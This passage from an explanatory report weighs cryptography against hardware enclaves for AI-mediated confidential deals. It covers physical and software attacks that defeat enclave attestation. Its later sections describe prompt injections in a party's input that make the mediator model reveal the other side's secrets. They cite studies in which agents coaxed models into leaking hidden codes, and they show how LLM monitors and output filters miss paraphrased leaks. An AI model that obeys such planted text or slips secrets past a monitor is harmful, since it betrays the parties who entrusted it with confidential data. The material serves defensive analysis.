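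Those figures imply that about 73% of the colourings were valid, so always answering yes would have more than doubled the score. The low score may have been partly due to the prompt, which said that the colours were numbered 1 to 3 but gave an example that used 0, 1 and 2. Current models are much stronger, but a few lines of ordinary code can check a colouring perfectly. Shumailov and colleagues noticed that models were better at writing such code than at checking colourings themselves.

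The case for a model is much stronger when the inputs have no fixed form. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes two banks that each keep a confidential list of suspicious accounts. One bank's list mentions a shell company that routes funds, and the other's mentions a front business with pass-through transfers. Private set intersection, a standard cryptographic tool, would find no match because it looks for identical or nearly identical entries. A language model could recognise that both entries describe the same kind of scheme. Duddu and He built a prototype for such tasks that runs the model in an enclave and screens its answers.

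Another of the paper's examples shows the risk of loose categories. Three parties hold lists of drugs and ask which classes with a bleeding risk all three prescribe. The paper's expected answer is anticoagulants and NSAIDs, a group of common painkillers. But the second party's list contains only clopidogrel and naproxen. Clopidogrel prevents clots differently from anticoagulants, and doctors normally class it as an antiplatelet drug instead. If each party first looked up its drugs locally in a standard table, private set intersection could compare the classes exactly and return only NSAIDs.

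### The case against proving selected properties

An engineer could try to sell the hardening method with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof might show that the method passes an agreed simulation without revealing temperatures or timings. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer may not know which properties to ask about.

Their example is a buyer looking for a forklift. The seller proves that the product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses less than a certain amount of gasoline. The buyer pays and receives an elephant, having never thought to ask whether the product needs 40 gallons of water a day or suffers from emotional neglect. A buyer could keep asking for more proofs, but each one costs money, and the buyer may never think of the important question. An agent that could inspect the product would see that it was an elephant and know to ask about its needs.

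This objection is strong for new inventions, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a new product can fail. It is much weaker for familiar goods such as medical records, where a buyer can use a standard checklist and a warranty can cover problems the checklist misses. An agent in an enclave can also miss the elephant if the seller shows it only a document about lifting capacity.

Stephenson and colleagues also object that a proved property can itself be valuable. During the Second World War, rival programmes that learned someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have known the goal was reachable and avoided dead ends. Similarly, given proof that the engineer had doubled the life of turbine blades, the investor might fund its own research instead of buying the recipe.

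An NDAI agreement handles this better because the investor's agent can pay at the moment it accepts, so the investor gets the good news only by buying the method. A proof that the engineer gives away before the sale lacks this protection. The parties could tie each proof to a payment, but Stephenson and colleagues expect that to be very costly and doubt that it would prevent every leak.

Their case against full MPC is weaker because it assumes the invention would be split among several signers, who might collude or demand a share of the profits in return for their approval. The engineer and the investor could instead run a two-party protocol themselves. The real obstacle is the amount of computation needed to run two AI agents under encryption.

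They also consider indistinguishability obfuscation, which would turn the agents into a scrambled program that anyone could run but nobody could understand. It would need neither an enclave nor a group of signers. However, it remains largely theoretical, and Cerezo Sánchez estimates that known constructions slow programs down by a factor of at least 2¹⁰⁰.

### The case for cryptography

In a paper describing Raziel, a system for private contracts on a blockchain, Cerezo Sánchez claims that secure computation offers a practical solution to Arrow's paradox, because a buyer can calculate what information is worth without seeing it. The paper calls reliance on trusted hardware "a risky bet", since fixing a flaw in a chip may require replacing the chip, and bases Raziel on MPC instead.

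In Raziel's measurements, the millionaires' problem took 96 AND gates and about a millisecond, while pricing an option to exchange one risky asset for another took 267,507 gates and 0.8 seconds. The parties can keep their estimates of prices and volatility private because a standard formula turns those estimates into the option's value. A cryptographic technique called private function evaluation can also hide the formula. One party supplies it and the others learn only its size, but hiding it makes the circuit considerably larger.

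Cryptography therefore solves the paradox without an enclave when a known formula can calculate the information's value. Most inventions have no such formula. To value a new way to harden turbine blades, for example, someone has to read the test data and decide whether they are convincing.

Cerezo Sánchez also proposes selling the use of information without handing it over. A company could let customers run calculations on its encrypted market data and charge for each result. The customers would never have a copy of the data to resell, although they could resell the results. An NDAI agreement cannot offer this protection after a sale, because the buyer then has the idea itself.

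### Who gets the answer first

In the age-range example, the second company decodes the answer first and could then disconnect without sharing it with the first company. Changing the order would only give the first company the same opportunity.

The computer scientist Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no exchange of messages can fully solve this problem for two parties. He considered two people tossing a fair coin over a network, where either can quit early. As the messages arrive, each person must go from not knowing the result to knowing it, and one may get there slightly before the other. In a protocol with r rounds, a cheat can bias the result by at least an amount proportional to 1/r. More rounds can reduce this bias but never eliminate it. With more parties, an honest majority can finish the calculation even if someone quits.

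In two-party MPC, either party can quit, and both have an interest in the result. An enclave's host can also cut the connection, but the parties can choose a neutral host.

Deposits can discourage quitting in both systems. Cerezo Sánchez cites earlier work that used Bitcoin to make MPC fair, and suggests confiscating a large deposit from anyone who misbehaves. Suppose the engineer and the investor each deposit $1 million. An investor who takes the answer and disconnects loses that money. This deters quitting if the answer is worth $100,000, but if it is a recipe worth $10 million, the investor would still profit by quitting.

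### Replacing the mediator in game theory

In game theory, a mediator is someone who privately advises each player on what to do. Suppose two companies must decide at the same time whether to expand in the same market.

| | B holds back | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | $4m each | A gets $1m, B gets $5m |
| **A expands** | A gets $5m, B gets $1m | $0 each |

Without advice, in the only equilibrium that treats the companies alike, each tosses a coin to choose its move and earns $2.5 million on average. A mediator can raise that average to $3.33 million by picking at random among the three outcomes in which at least one company holds back, and telling each company only its own move. A company told to expand knows that the other will hold back, so it obeys. A company told to hold back thinks the other is equally likely to expand or hold back. It would expect $2.5 million from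 either move, so it has no reason to disobey.

Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin showed in 2000 that two players can replace this mediator with a cryptographic protocol, in which they exchange messages and each learns only its own recommendation. If one player sees its recommendation first and quits, the other can choose the move that hurts the quitter most. Here, the other company would expand, leaving the quitter with at most $1 million. The threat of this punishment gets around the fairness problem when players care only about their payoffs.

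The result applies to a mediator that draws random numbers and gives advice, but it does not reduce the resources needed to replace one that reads two business plans and decides which is riskier.

### Combining the two

Shumailov and colleagues suggest having a model write the circuit and using cryptography to run it. If the parties give the model only the question and none of their secrets, it doesn't need an enclave, and both parties can inspect the circuit.

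For example, the engineer and the investor might ask a model how to calculate whether the hardening method would pay for itself within two years. Suppose the investor replaces 1,000 blades a year at $2,000 each, and hardened blades last twice as long. The investor would then need only 500 blades a year, saving $1 million. Hardening them at $300 each would cost $150,000, leaving $850,000 a year. If the equipment costs $1.2 million, it would pay for itself in about 1.4 years. MPC could do this arithmetic in a fraction of a second without revealing anyone's figures. But the result depends on the engineer's claim that hardened blades last twice as long, and checking that claim still requires judgement.

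The parties could also let a model in an enclave read their secrets and write a circuit tailored to those secrets. They would then have to keep the circuit private too, because its design could reveal what the model had read.

Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing a secret among several enclaves, which also combines cryptography with hardware. This protects an invention in storage, but an AI agent cannot evaluate the invention from a single share. Either one enclave has to reassemble the invention for the agent to read, or the enclaves have to run the agent under MPC, which is slower.

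For calculations small enough for MPC, each party could run its side of the protocol inside an enclave. Attestation would show that everyone was following the protocol, so they could use a faster one designed for honest-but-curious parties. Someone who broke into one enclave would still see only encrypted messages and that party's own input. Cerezo Sánchez prefers MPC but expects people to combine it with enclaves to improve performance.

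### Which tool fits which task

| Task | Suitable tool | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a plaintiff's and a defendant's limits overlap | MPC | The inputs are two numbers and the rule is exact |
| Run a sealed-bid auction | MPC | A small circuit can pick the winner and the price |
| Prove one known property of a secret file | Zero-knowledge proof | The buyer already knows what to ask |
| Check a large dataset against a published list of rules | Ordinary code in an enclave | The rules are exact, but cryptography may be slow on so much data |
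| Find out whether two research groups are running the same experiment | Model in a GPU enclave | The groups describe their work in different ways |
| Decide whether to buy an invention | AI agents in a GPU enclave | The buyer's agent has to read all the evidence and judge it |

The choice also depends on how valuable the secret is. Two countries on the brink of war might not trust any chip with the locations of their weapons. They could instead use MPC to answer a simpler question, such as whether both have fewer than 500 missiles. They would learn less than they could from a model, but no single machine would hold both countries' secrets.

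## Can the hardware be trusted to keep the secrets?

Enclaves on current Intel and AMD servers do not reliably protect a secret from someone who can open the machine. Researchers demonstrated this in October 2025 with equipment costing under $1,000. Both companies exclude such attacks from the protection they promise, and neither has fixed the weakness. A mediator's confidentiality therefore depends heavily on where its machine is kept and who has physical access to it.

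### What the parties rely on

Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an enclave lets one company run the chip, another secure it, and other people control the data. In the turbine session, the host runs the chip, Intel or AMD secures it, and the engineer and the investor control the data. This separation holds only under certain conditions.

The private keys behind the attestation have to stay secret. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes how attestations are signed in Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines (simulated computers that share one server). Intel certifies a key that belongs to one particular server, that key vouches for a second key, and the second key signs the attestations. Anyone who obtains either of the server's private keys can sign false attestations.

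A mistake in the firmware, the low-level software that sets up the chip's protections, can leave those protections off while the attestation looks normal.

The hardware can be trusted to keep the secrets only if nobody tampers with the machine while it is running. Memory encryption protects against a thief who removes a memory module and examines it later, but Intel and AMD exclude active tampering from the attacks their hardware is designed to stop.

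Finally, the host must be unable to return the enclave's memory to an earlier state. For example, a program that compares Alice's and Bob's fortunes might use a counter to allow only one session. If the host could restore the old counter, Alice could repeat the query as often as she liked.

### TEE.fail

Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of both major manufacturers. Earlier work had estimated that the necessary equipment would cost about $170,000.

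On Intel servers, the attack defeated TDX and SGX, which protects individual programs. The researchers extracted attestation keys from machines that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. On AMD servers, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. The forged Intel attestations also let them pass Nvidia's check while running the work without any protection, although they did not break into Nvidia's graphics chips. The applications they did this to included a chat interface for a language model, which is close to what an AI mediator would use.

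The stolen attestation keys matter most for mediation, because an attacker with one machine's key can make an ordinary computer pass for a genuine enclave, whereas reading that machine's memory reveals only the secrets on it.

A host with such a key could forge a document that contained the host's own public key and passed all of the engineer's checks. The engineer would then encrypt the hardening method with that key, and the host could read it. The host could also send the investor any answer it liked, and no program would be there to delete anything.

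The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail came only weeks after two other attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says those two applied to an older generation of its servers. TEE.fail extended the problem to servers with DDR5, the newer type of memory.

Intel announced that the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

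### What changed in 2026

Researchers published further attacks in 2026, including two that a dishonest host could carry out with software alone.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it weakens | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's attestation indirectly | Out of scope |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Control of the host's software | AMD SEV-SNP | Updates from AMD |
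| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of the host's firmware | AMD SEV-SNP | Updates from AMD |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Brief physical access, control of the host's software and $159 of parts | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP to a lesser extent | Out of scope |

Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany discovered StackWarp. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) explains that the flaw let a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine and expose secrets there. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released its main updates in July and October 2025, before the researchers disclosed it publicly.

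The Fabricked attack was worse for anyone relying on attestation. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack, developed at ETH Zurich, gave a malicious host access to protected memory and let it forge attestations, with a 100% success rate. The researchers told AMD about it in August 2025 and published it in April 2026. Two parties using an unpatched machine could have made every recommended check without detecting the attack.

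Parties can reduce the risk of the hardware leaking their secrets by refusing machines that lack the latest updates. Intel's attestations include a security version number that lets them check this. The number is useful only if the attestation is genuine, and nobody can use it to check for flaws that researchers have not yet found.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) found that Intel's and AMD's server processors can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that it is current. The researchers built a device that makes a processor accept old data as new. On Intel TDX, they could forge an attestation so that a machine with a hidden backdoor passed as a trusted one. An attacker needs brief physical access to the server only once and can do the rest through software. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* adds that no simple software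 patch is feasible and that both companies again placed the attack outside their threat models.

Manufacturers also exclude some software attacks from the protection they promise. TDXRay is a set of tools that lets a host trace how an Intel-protected virtual machine uses its memory, a side channel that may reveal what the program is doing. After reviewing the research, AMD said in its TDXRay bulletin that it considered all the techniques known, documented and out of scope for its own product.

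The connection between a user and an enclave can also be attacked. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could divert users to a compromised machine while they believed they had verified a legitimate one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp. In the turbine session, the attestation ties the encryption key to the right program, but the engineer would also need to know which machine was running it.

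### Who should host the machine?

Cloud customers can often accept that the hardware's security guarantees exclude physical attacks, because the cloud company guards its buildings and has little interest in any one customer's data. In a mediation, though, one of the parties may have physical access to the hardware.

An investor who hosted the turbine session could use $1,000 of equipment to obtain a method with an agreed price of $7 million. An engineer who hosted it could read the investor's costs and forge a "yes". Chip makers do not promise to prevent either attack. Two parties who do not trust each other should therefore not use a machine that either of them can physically access, however carefully they check the attestation.

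A neutral host is the obvious alternative. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. These measures would keep a stranger with a briefcase of equipment away from the servers, but De Meulemeester and colleagues list other ways to gain access, such as through a dishonest technician, a server altered before delivery, or a government that compels the host to give it access.

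Compelled access is a particular problem when a state has an interest in the result. For example, a company under audit might object to a host that the regulator's own government could compel. The Ritual engineer points to national security letters, with which the US government demands records and forbids the recipient to tell the customer. It issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The engineer also speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell, and that a government could demand those keys and use them, with the host's cooperation, to open the enclave.

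The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on verifying Google's firmware before moving to Apple. Glaze thinks it is a mistake to use enclaves to avoid having to trust the host. Glaze sees their purpose as making it too expensive for anyone to force a provider to hand over customer data. Providers have their own reason not to steal the data, since a single whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions.

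That is a reasonable basis for a commercial deal, where the parties can also choose a host with no stake in turbines and sign a contract with it. It is a much weaker basis for two countries comparing their weapons, because a government might value the secret more than any cloud company values its reputation.

### Proving where a machine stands

Choosing a neutral host helps only if the parties can tell they are using its machines. An ordinary attestation identifies the program and the type of chip, but not where the chip is. According to the Ritual engineer, anyone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and produce an Intel attestation that looked just like one from Google's data centre.

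Google has since published a registry in which anyone can look up whether an Intel TDX machine is one of its own. The lookup uses the machine's identifier, which appears in the certificate for its key. If someone steals a key from a machine in a basement, the key's certificate still carries that machine's identifier, so the lookup fails. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, has built this check into its verification software. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows developers how to verify the particular virtual machine as well as the host.

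Flashbots would prefer a method that any hosting company could adopt. Intel has proposed one called Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which the hosting company signs a statement that it owns a given machine. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that such a statement describes the company's inventory at one moment. A dishonest operator could carry a listed machine out of the building, and it would still pass the check until the statement expired or the company corrected its records.

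Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues propose a stronger check. Their design compares the processor's attestation with evidence from a second security chip in the server, certified by the data centre. The two must agree, so an attacker cannot easily combine a genuine attestation from one machine with evidence from another. The design can also verify the software that manages the virtual machines. The team built it on Intel machines in Google's cloud. AMD's chips do not yet provide all the measurements it needs.

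The parties to a single mediation have a simpler option, which Chuang and colleagues call whitelisting. They can agree beforehand on one processor that they know is in a secure place and send their secrets only to that one.

All of these checks rely on the data centre's honesty. Rezabek and colleagues describe it as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". The hardware was supposed to make such a party unnecessary, but the data centre has an easier job than a human mediator. It must keep people away from a server, but it doesn't have to read the hardening method or judge its value.

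### Splitting a secret among enclaves

The parties could also avoid depending on one machine by dividing the secret among enclaves from several providers, as Stephenson and colleagues suggest.

The benefit of using several enclaves depends on what each one holds. Suppose each of three enclaves has an independent 5% chance of a breach. If all three hold the complete secret, the chance of a leak rises from 5% to about 14%. If each holds only a share and a thief needs all three, the chance falls to 1 in 8,000. Complete copies help to detect wrong answers, because the parties can ask all three enclaves the same question and compare the results. The Ritual engineer observes that adding operators strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality, unless the operators use MPC.

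Breaches may not be independent, however. StackWarp and Fabricked affected only AMD, so a second share in an Intel enclave would have protected the secret. But TEE.fail and DDRop affected both AMD and Intel, and the same technicians can reach two servers in the same room. To guard against physical attacks, the shares need to be on different chips, in different buildings run by different hosts.

A model has to read the whole hardening method at once, so during the session the secret is usually only as safe as a single enclave.

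### How valuable a secret can the hardware protect?

In the NDAI model, the hardware can be trusted with secrets worth up to a security limit Φ, above which a breach becomes profitable. Stephenson and colleagues assume that a theft requires k providers to collude. The colluding providers divide the secret's value ω equally, and each pays a penalty C if caught.

Let q be the probability of catching the group. Each colluder then expects to gain (1 − q)ω/k and to lose qC. Collusion does not pay if

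(1 − q)ω/k ≤ qC, which means ω ≤ kqC/(1 − q).

The right side of the second inequality is Φ. To calculate it, one has to know how q depends on p, the probability of detecting a breach at any one provider. If one detected breach is enough to expose the group, q is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and

Φ = k[1 − (1 − p)^k]C/(1 − p)^k.

This is the formula that Stephenson and colleagues print. But the inequality from which they claim to derive it uses q = p^k, the probability of detecting all k breaches. Solving that inequality correctly gives

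Φ = kp^kC/(1 − p^k).

The two results are far apart. The table shows them for p = 0.5.

| Providers who must collude | Φ if one detected breach is enough | Φ if all breaches must be detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C |
| 2 | 6C | 0.67C |
| 3 | 21C | 0.43C |

With three colluders and a penalty of $10 million each, the limit is $210 million by the printed formula and $4.3 million by the printed inequality. The $10 million hardening method would therefore be safe under the formula but not under the inequality. Splitting helps under the formula, but under the inequality (last column) each additional colluder makes theft more attractive.

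The inequality in the paper's main text probably contains a misprint. It uses p^k, p to the power of k, where the appendix uses p_k, the probability of catching a group of size k. The appendix also treats one detected breach as enough, which is more sensible because an investigator who catches one provider can look for the others.

The appendix estimates the limit for five cloud providers, any three of which could together recover the secret. It assumes a 0.5% chance of detecting a breach at one provider. It also assumes that larger conspiracies are easier to detect, which raises the chance of catching three colluders to 4.4%. Under these assumptions, the limit is 0.138C.

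For C, Stephenson and colleagues use the value of a provider's entire confidential computing business. They assume a market with annual revenue of $15 billion, a profit margin of 25% and a discount rate of 10%, which gives a total value of $37.5 billion, or $7.5 billion for each of the five providers. The most valuable secret the providers could protect is then worth about $1.03 billion.

They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result depends heavily on them. If conspiracies attract no additional attention, the limit falls to about $340 million. If investigators had to detect all three breaches, it would be about $2,800. If a single enclave holds the whole secret, as it normally must while a model reads it, the same figures give a limit of about $38 million.

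That would still cover the hardening method, but only if the thief is the cloud company itself. A technician acting alone has far less than $7.5 billion to lose. If he would lose $2 million in earnings and fines, and the chance of detection is again 0.5%, the limit is about $10,000. The company's own supervision might make detection much more likely, which is one reason to prefer a host with strict access controls.

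The detection probability is a guess. Stephenson and colleagues expect that a breach may leave traces in the machine's logs, but in one of the DDRop attacks, the victim's virtual machine kept running with its attestation status unchanged. The estimate also covers only a single breach. A thief who could use one stolen key to impersonate enclaves in many sessions would weigh the penalty against the combined value of all the secrets.

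The Ritual engineer was once asked whether one could trust a decentralised network of enclaves with a billion dollars, and answered, "No, but I believe we can get there." The long-term hope described in the essay is open hardware whose keys would be very hard to extract, even for someone holding the chip. Research on such hardware is years from producing a usable enclave.

### What an attestation can show about deletion

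Stephenson and colleagues write that an enclave "provably" deletes an invention if there is no deal. This is true only in a limited sense, because an attestation contains no record of deletion.

According to Rezabek and colleagues, an Intel TDX attestation contains fingerprints of the software the machine loaded, its security settings and version number, and 64 bytes that the program can fill with any data. These show that the enclave started with the agreed program but don't show the deletion itself, so the engineer still has to infer it from the program's code and trust the hardware to carry it out.

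For better evidence, the engineer can have the program produce a second attestation after it erases the secrets. The 64 bytes would contain a new nonce and a code meaning "erased". This would show that the program had reached the end, which the first attestation cannot do because the host might cut the power halfway through. If the second attestation never arrived, the engineer would know that something had gone wrong and that an encrypted copy of the secrets might remain in memory.

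Even a genuine second attestation cannot show that no other copy exists. Someone who broke into the enclave during the session could have copied the method before the program erased it. A host with a stolen attestation key could sign the word "erased" without running the program. Erasing a secret also requires overwriting it, and DDRop showed that a tampered machine can keep the old contents without the processor detecting that the overwrite failed.

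Deletion protects the engineer against attacks discovered later. If the program erased the method and the session's private key, someone who extracts the machine's attestation key a year later can impersonate the enclave in new sessions but cannot recover the old one. Systems with permanent keys lack this protection. Chuang and colleagues obtained the master key of Secret, a blockchain network for private contracts, by attacking a single machine, because every machine that validates its transactions shares that key. A mediator should therefore create new keys for every session and hold the secrets as briefly as possible.

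## Can the model be stopped from revealing what it has read?

Even if nobody can break into an enclave, the answer it sends out can contain the secret. Suppose the engineer and the investor allow a page of explanation about the hardening method instead of only a yes or no. The engineer's description is free text, so it could include a sentence telling the model to mention the investor's production costs. If the model follows this instruction, the enclave will encrypt and sign the costs and deliver them to the engineer, and every attestation will still be genuine.

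Such a sentence is a prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that makes the model follow the writer's instructions instead of the agreed ones. An injection can sway the verdict or extract a secret, and to extract a secret it only has to make the model mention it. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) explain in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. Labels mark which is which, but nothing in the model's design enforces them, and the model learns to respect them only through training.

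### Telling the model to keep quiet

Serpa and colleagues gave 363 models a random 16-character code and told them never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to talk each model into revealing the code. It succeeded with 296 and could not test 17. The remaining 50, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did not reveal it. About 2,700 conversations with the most resistant models produced only one code.

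The newest models are therefore much harder than most to persuade to reveal a secret. But most of the models that kept the secret are closed, and the parties to a mediation may prefer an open model they can test themselves. A random code is also easier to protect than a hardening method, which a model can reveal by describing it.

Models still occasionally follow instructions hidden in documents. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a July benchmark in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt success rate was 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

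How well a secrecy rule works depends heavily on its wording. In tests that *The Framing Gap* (2026) describes, a rule against revealing a secret "in any form" cut the success rate of hidden instructions from 31.9% to zero. A rule that listed particular forbidden behaviours without that phrase let 48.8% succeed. The parties would have to find the right wording before the session, without knowing what either side will try. Serpa and colleagues advise developers to enforce critical rules outside the model.

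### Narrowing the output

An output constraint, like the filter in the turbine session, works even if the model has followed an attacker's instructions. If there are N permitted outputs, including any error message, the text of one answer can reveal at most log₂ N bits.

| Permitted output | Possible outputs | Most it can reveal | What the parties give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit | Any reason for the answer |
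| One of 16 agreed reasons | 16 | 4 bits | Reasons nobody thought of beforehand |
| A price up to $10 million, in steps of $100,000 | 100 | 6.6 bits | An exact price |
| A price up to $10 million, to the dollar | 10 million | 23.3 bits | Any explanation of the price |
| A page of free text | Practically unlimited | Thousands of bits | Nothing |

Suppose the hardening recipe consists of ten settings with three digits each, or about 100 bits. An investor who had taken control of the model would need at least 100 sessions to extract the recipe if each session output only a yes or no. The investor would need at least 15 sessions if the output were a price in steps of $100,000, at least five if it were a price to the dollar, and one if it were a page of text.

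Restricting the model to a list of allowed answers limits how much of the recipe can leak, but not which part. If the investor could also submit free text, they could tell the model to answer "yes" whenever the recipe uses a temperature above 900 degrees. The filter would let that answer through because "yes" is on the list. One bit may be all the investor needs, as in the choice between furnaces A and B.

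Output constraints also make the mediator less useful. An engineer who gets a "no" does not learn whether the problem was the cost or the test data. In a sale, the enclave must release the whole method. It can do this safely by sending the engineer's original file after both sides accept, so the model only has to give the investor its decision.

Another common defence is to restrict where the output goes. *The Framing Gap* reports that a list of approved destinations blocked every attack on agents that could send data elsewhere, but it also blocked legitimate traffic. Such a list helps little in a mediation, because the approved recipient is the person who must not learn the secret.

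### A prototype that allows free text

The prototype by Duddu and He, which builds on the TCME proposal, tries to make longer answers safe. They call it a trusted model environment and tested it on three tasks:

- **Questions about a private document.** One party supplies a document and the others ask questions about it. The test used 250 passages with five questions each. In one example, the model may say that Old English writers translated religious works from Latin, but must not mention the Tyne, Mercia or Early West Saxon.
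- **Categories that private collections share.** Each party supplies a set of documents, and all of them learn which categories appear in every set. The test used 250 short encyclopedia entries in 14 categories.
- **Questions to a private database.** One party supplies a database and the others query it. The test used 1,000 passages and 250 queries.

The prototype ran on a server with an Intel TDX processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU in confidential mode. Duddu and He tried three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Ministral-8B, gemma-2-9b and OLMo-2-7B. All three are small and old by current standards.

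The first defence is adversarial training. A program searches for the small change to the model's internal activations that makes a leak most likely, then adjusts the model so that it does not reveal the secret despite that change. This makes the model less likely to repeat secrets verbatim.

A second model, Qwen3-8B, then monitors each answer for anything that reveals the secret in different words. If it finds a leak, another run of Qwen3-8B rewrites the answer without the secret. If the program can't read the monitor's verdict, it treats the answer as a leak.

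Two more defences deal with what the host can observe from outside. The host cannot read an answer but can time it, and a longer answer takes longer to write. The model therefore always generates the same number of tokens, and the program removes the padding. The host might also see which database records the program reads. To hide this, the program reads every record in the same order each time, writes a short note on each one and answers from the notes. An observer's chance of picking out a relevant record fell from 63% to 5%.

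### Linking the model to the answer

The enclave signs a fingerprint at each stage so that the parties can check how it produced an answer. Leaving out the nonces, the main signatures are:

- σ_model = Sign(Hash(weights))
- σ_input = Sign(Hash(input))
- σ_answer = Sign(Hash(prompt, σ_input, σ_model, answer))

The last signature covers the other two, so nobody can later substitute another model or input without invalidating it. Further signatures cover the monitor's verdict and any rewrite. For a database, another signature records that the program read every entry.

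These checks take very little time. The hardware certifies one signing key inside the enclave, and that key signs everything else, which adds at most 0.014% to the running time. Fingerprinting a model's weights takes about a minute, but happens only at startup.

The chain shows that the monitor approved the answer but doesn't show whether the approval was correct. The input signature can also reveal a secret if the secret is short. Someone who received the hash of a plaintiff's settlement limit could hash every plausible figure until one matched, although Duddu and He state that a hash reveals nothing about a private value. Adding a long random number to the input before hashing would prevent such guessing.

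### What leaked and what it cost

Duddu and He attacked the prototype with hostile queries from automated tools and with indirect queries that asked the model to describe a secret or spell it out. The table shows how often answers in the first task revealed a secret, either verbatim or paraphrased.

| Model and type of query | No defences | After adversarial training | With monitor and rewriting too |
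|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, hostile | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| gemma-2-9b, hostile | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B, hostile | 59% | 21% | 2% |
| Ministral-8B, indirect | 64% | 21% | 2% |
| gemma-2-9b, indirect | 49% | 34% | 5% |
| OLMo-2-7B, indirect | 66% | 19% | 3% |

The undefended OLMo-2-7B leaked in 57% of hostile cases, counting only literal repetition. All these models ran inside a working enclave, so the first column shows how little the hardware does to prevent such leaks.

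The results for hostile queries were similar in the other tasks. With all defences on, 2% to 4% of answers leaked in the second task and up to 3% in the third. Adversarial training sometimes made indirect leaks more common. In the database task, the training raised gemma-2-9b's rate from 67% to 89%. The monitor and rewriting then brought the rate down to 5%.

The defences made the models slightly worse at other work, lowering their accuracy on general knowledge and common-sense questions by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. The models mostly did almost as well as before on the tasks themselves, but gemma-2-9b's score for finding shared categories fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

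Generating an answer took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds, the monitor added 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite added another 29.4. The total was 11 or 12 seconds without a rewrite and about 40 with one, which is acceptable for a business deal. Searching a database is much slower because the model has to read every record. At around two seconds each, 1,000 records would take over half an hour, and Duddu and He consider more than 100,000 prohibitive.

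### Would it protect a trade secret?

The secrets in these tests were names, places, dates and contact details that a standard program had marked in advance. A trade secret, however, is usually an idea. Suppose the engineer's method is to heat the blades in nitrogen for six hours. An answer that recommended "a long, hot treatment in a common gas" would contain no marked word but would give away most of the method. The monitor could catch this only if someone had specified which ideas to protect. Duddu and He acknowledge that their figures are a lower bound, because they did not count leaks of anything the program had failed to mark.

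The researchers also removed questions whose correct answer was a marked secret. This made the results easier to score, but it separated the secret from the answer more neatly than a real mediation would. For example, whether the hardening method pays for itself depends on the method, so a useful explanation has to come close to describing it.

Another problem is that Qwen3-8B served as both the monitor and the judge of how many leaks got past it, so it may miss the same paraphrased leak in both roles. The count of literal leaks does not have this problem, because it relies on matching text. The tests did detect some leaks that the monitor missed. It caught between 75% and 98% of leaks, depending on the task and the model.

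The attacks were limited too. One of the automated tools chose from five fixed strategies, whereas a competitor with millions of dollars at stake would keep inventing new ones. However, Duddu and He also tested queries designed to evade the monitor and found them ineffective after adversarial training.

### Repeated attempts

A small leak rate becomes a large one if an attacker can keep trying. If each query has a probability p of leaking, and the queries are independent, the probability of at least one leak in n queries is

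1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With the prototype's 3%, 50 queries would produce a leak about 78% of the time. Even at 1%, the figure would be 39%.

In practice, an attack that fails once often fails again, so attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack on an older model worked 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the attack would have worked 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

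The parties can limit the number of queries in a session, but if the model is open, any of them can rehearse attacks on their own copy beforehand. An attacker may have practiced a thousand times before the first real query, which is a good reason to combine open models with a narrow output.

### Secrets in harmless answers

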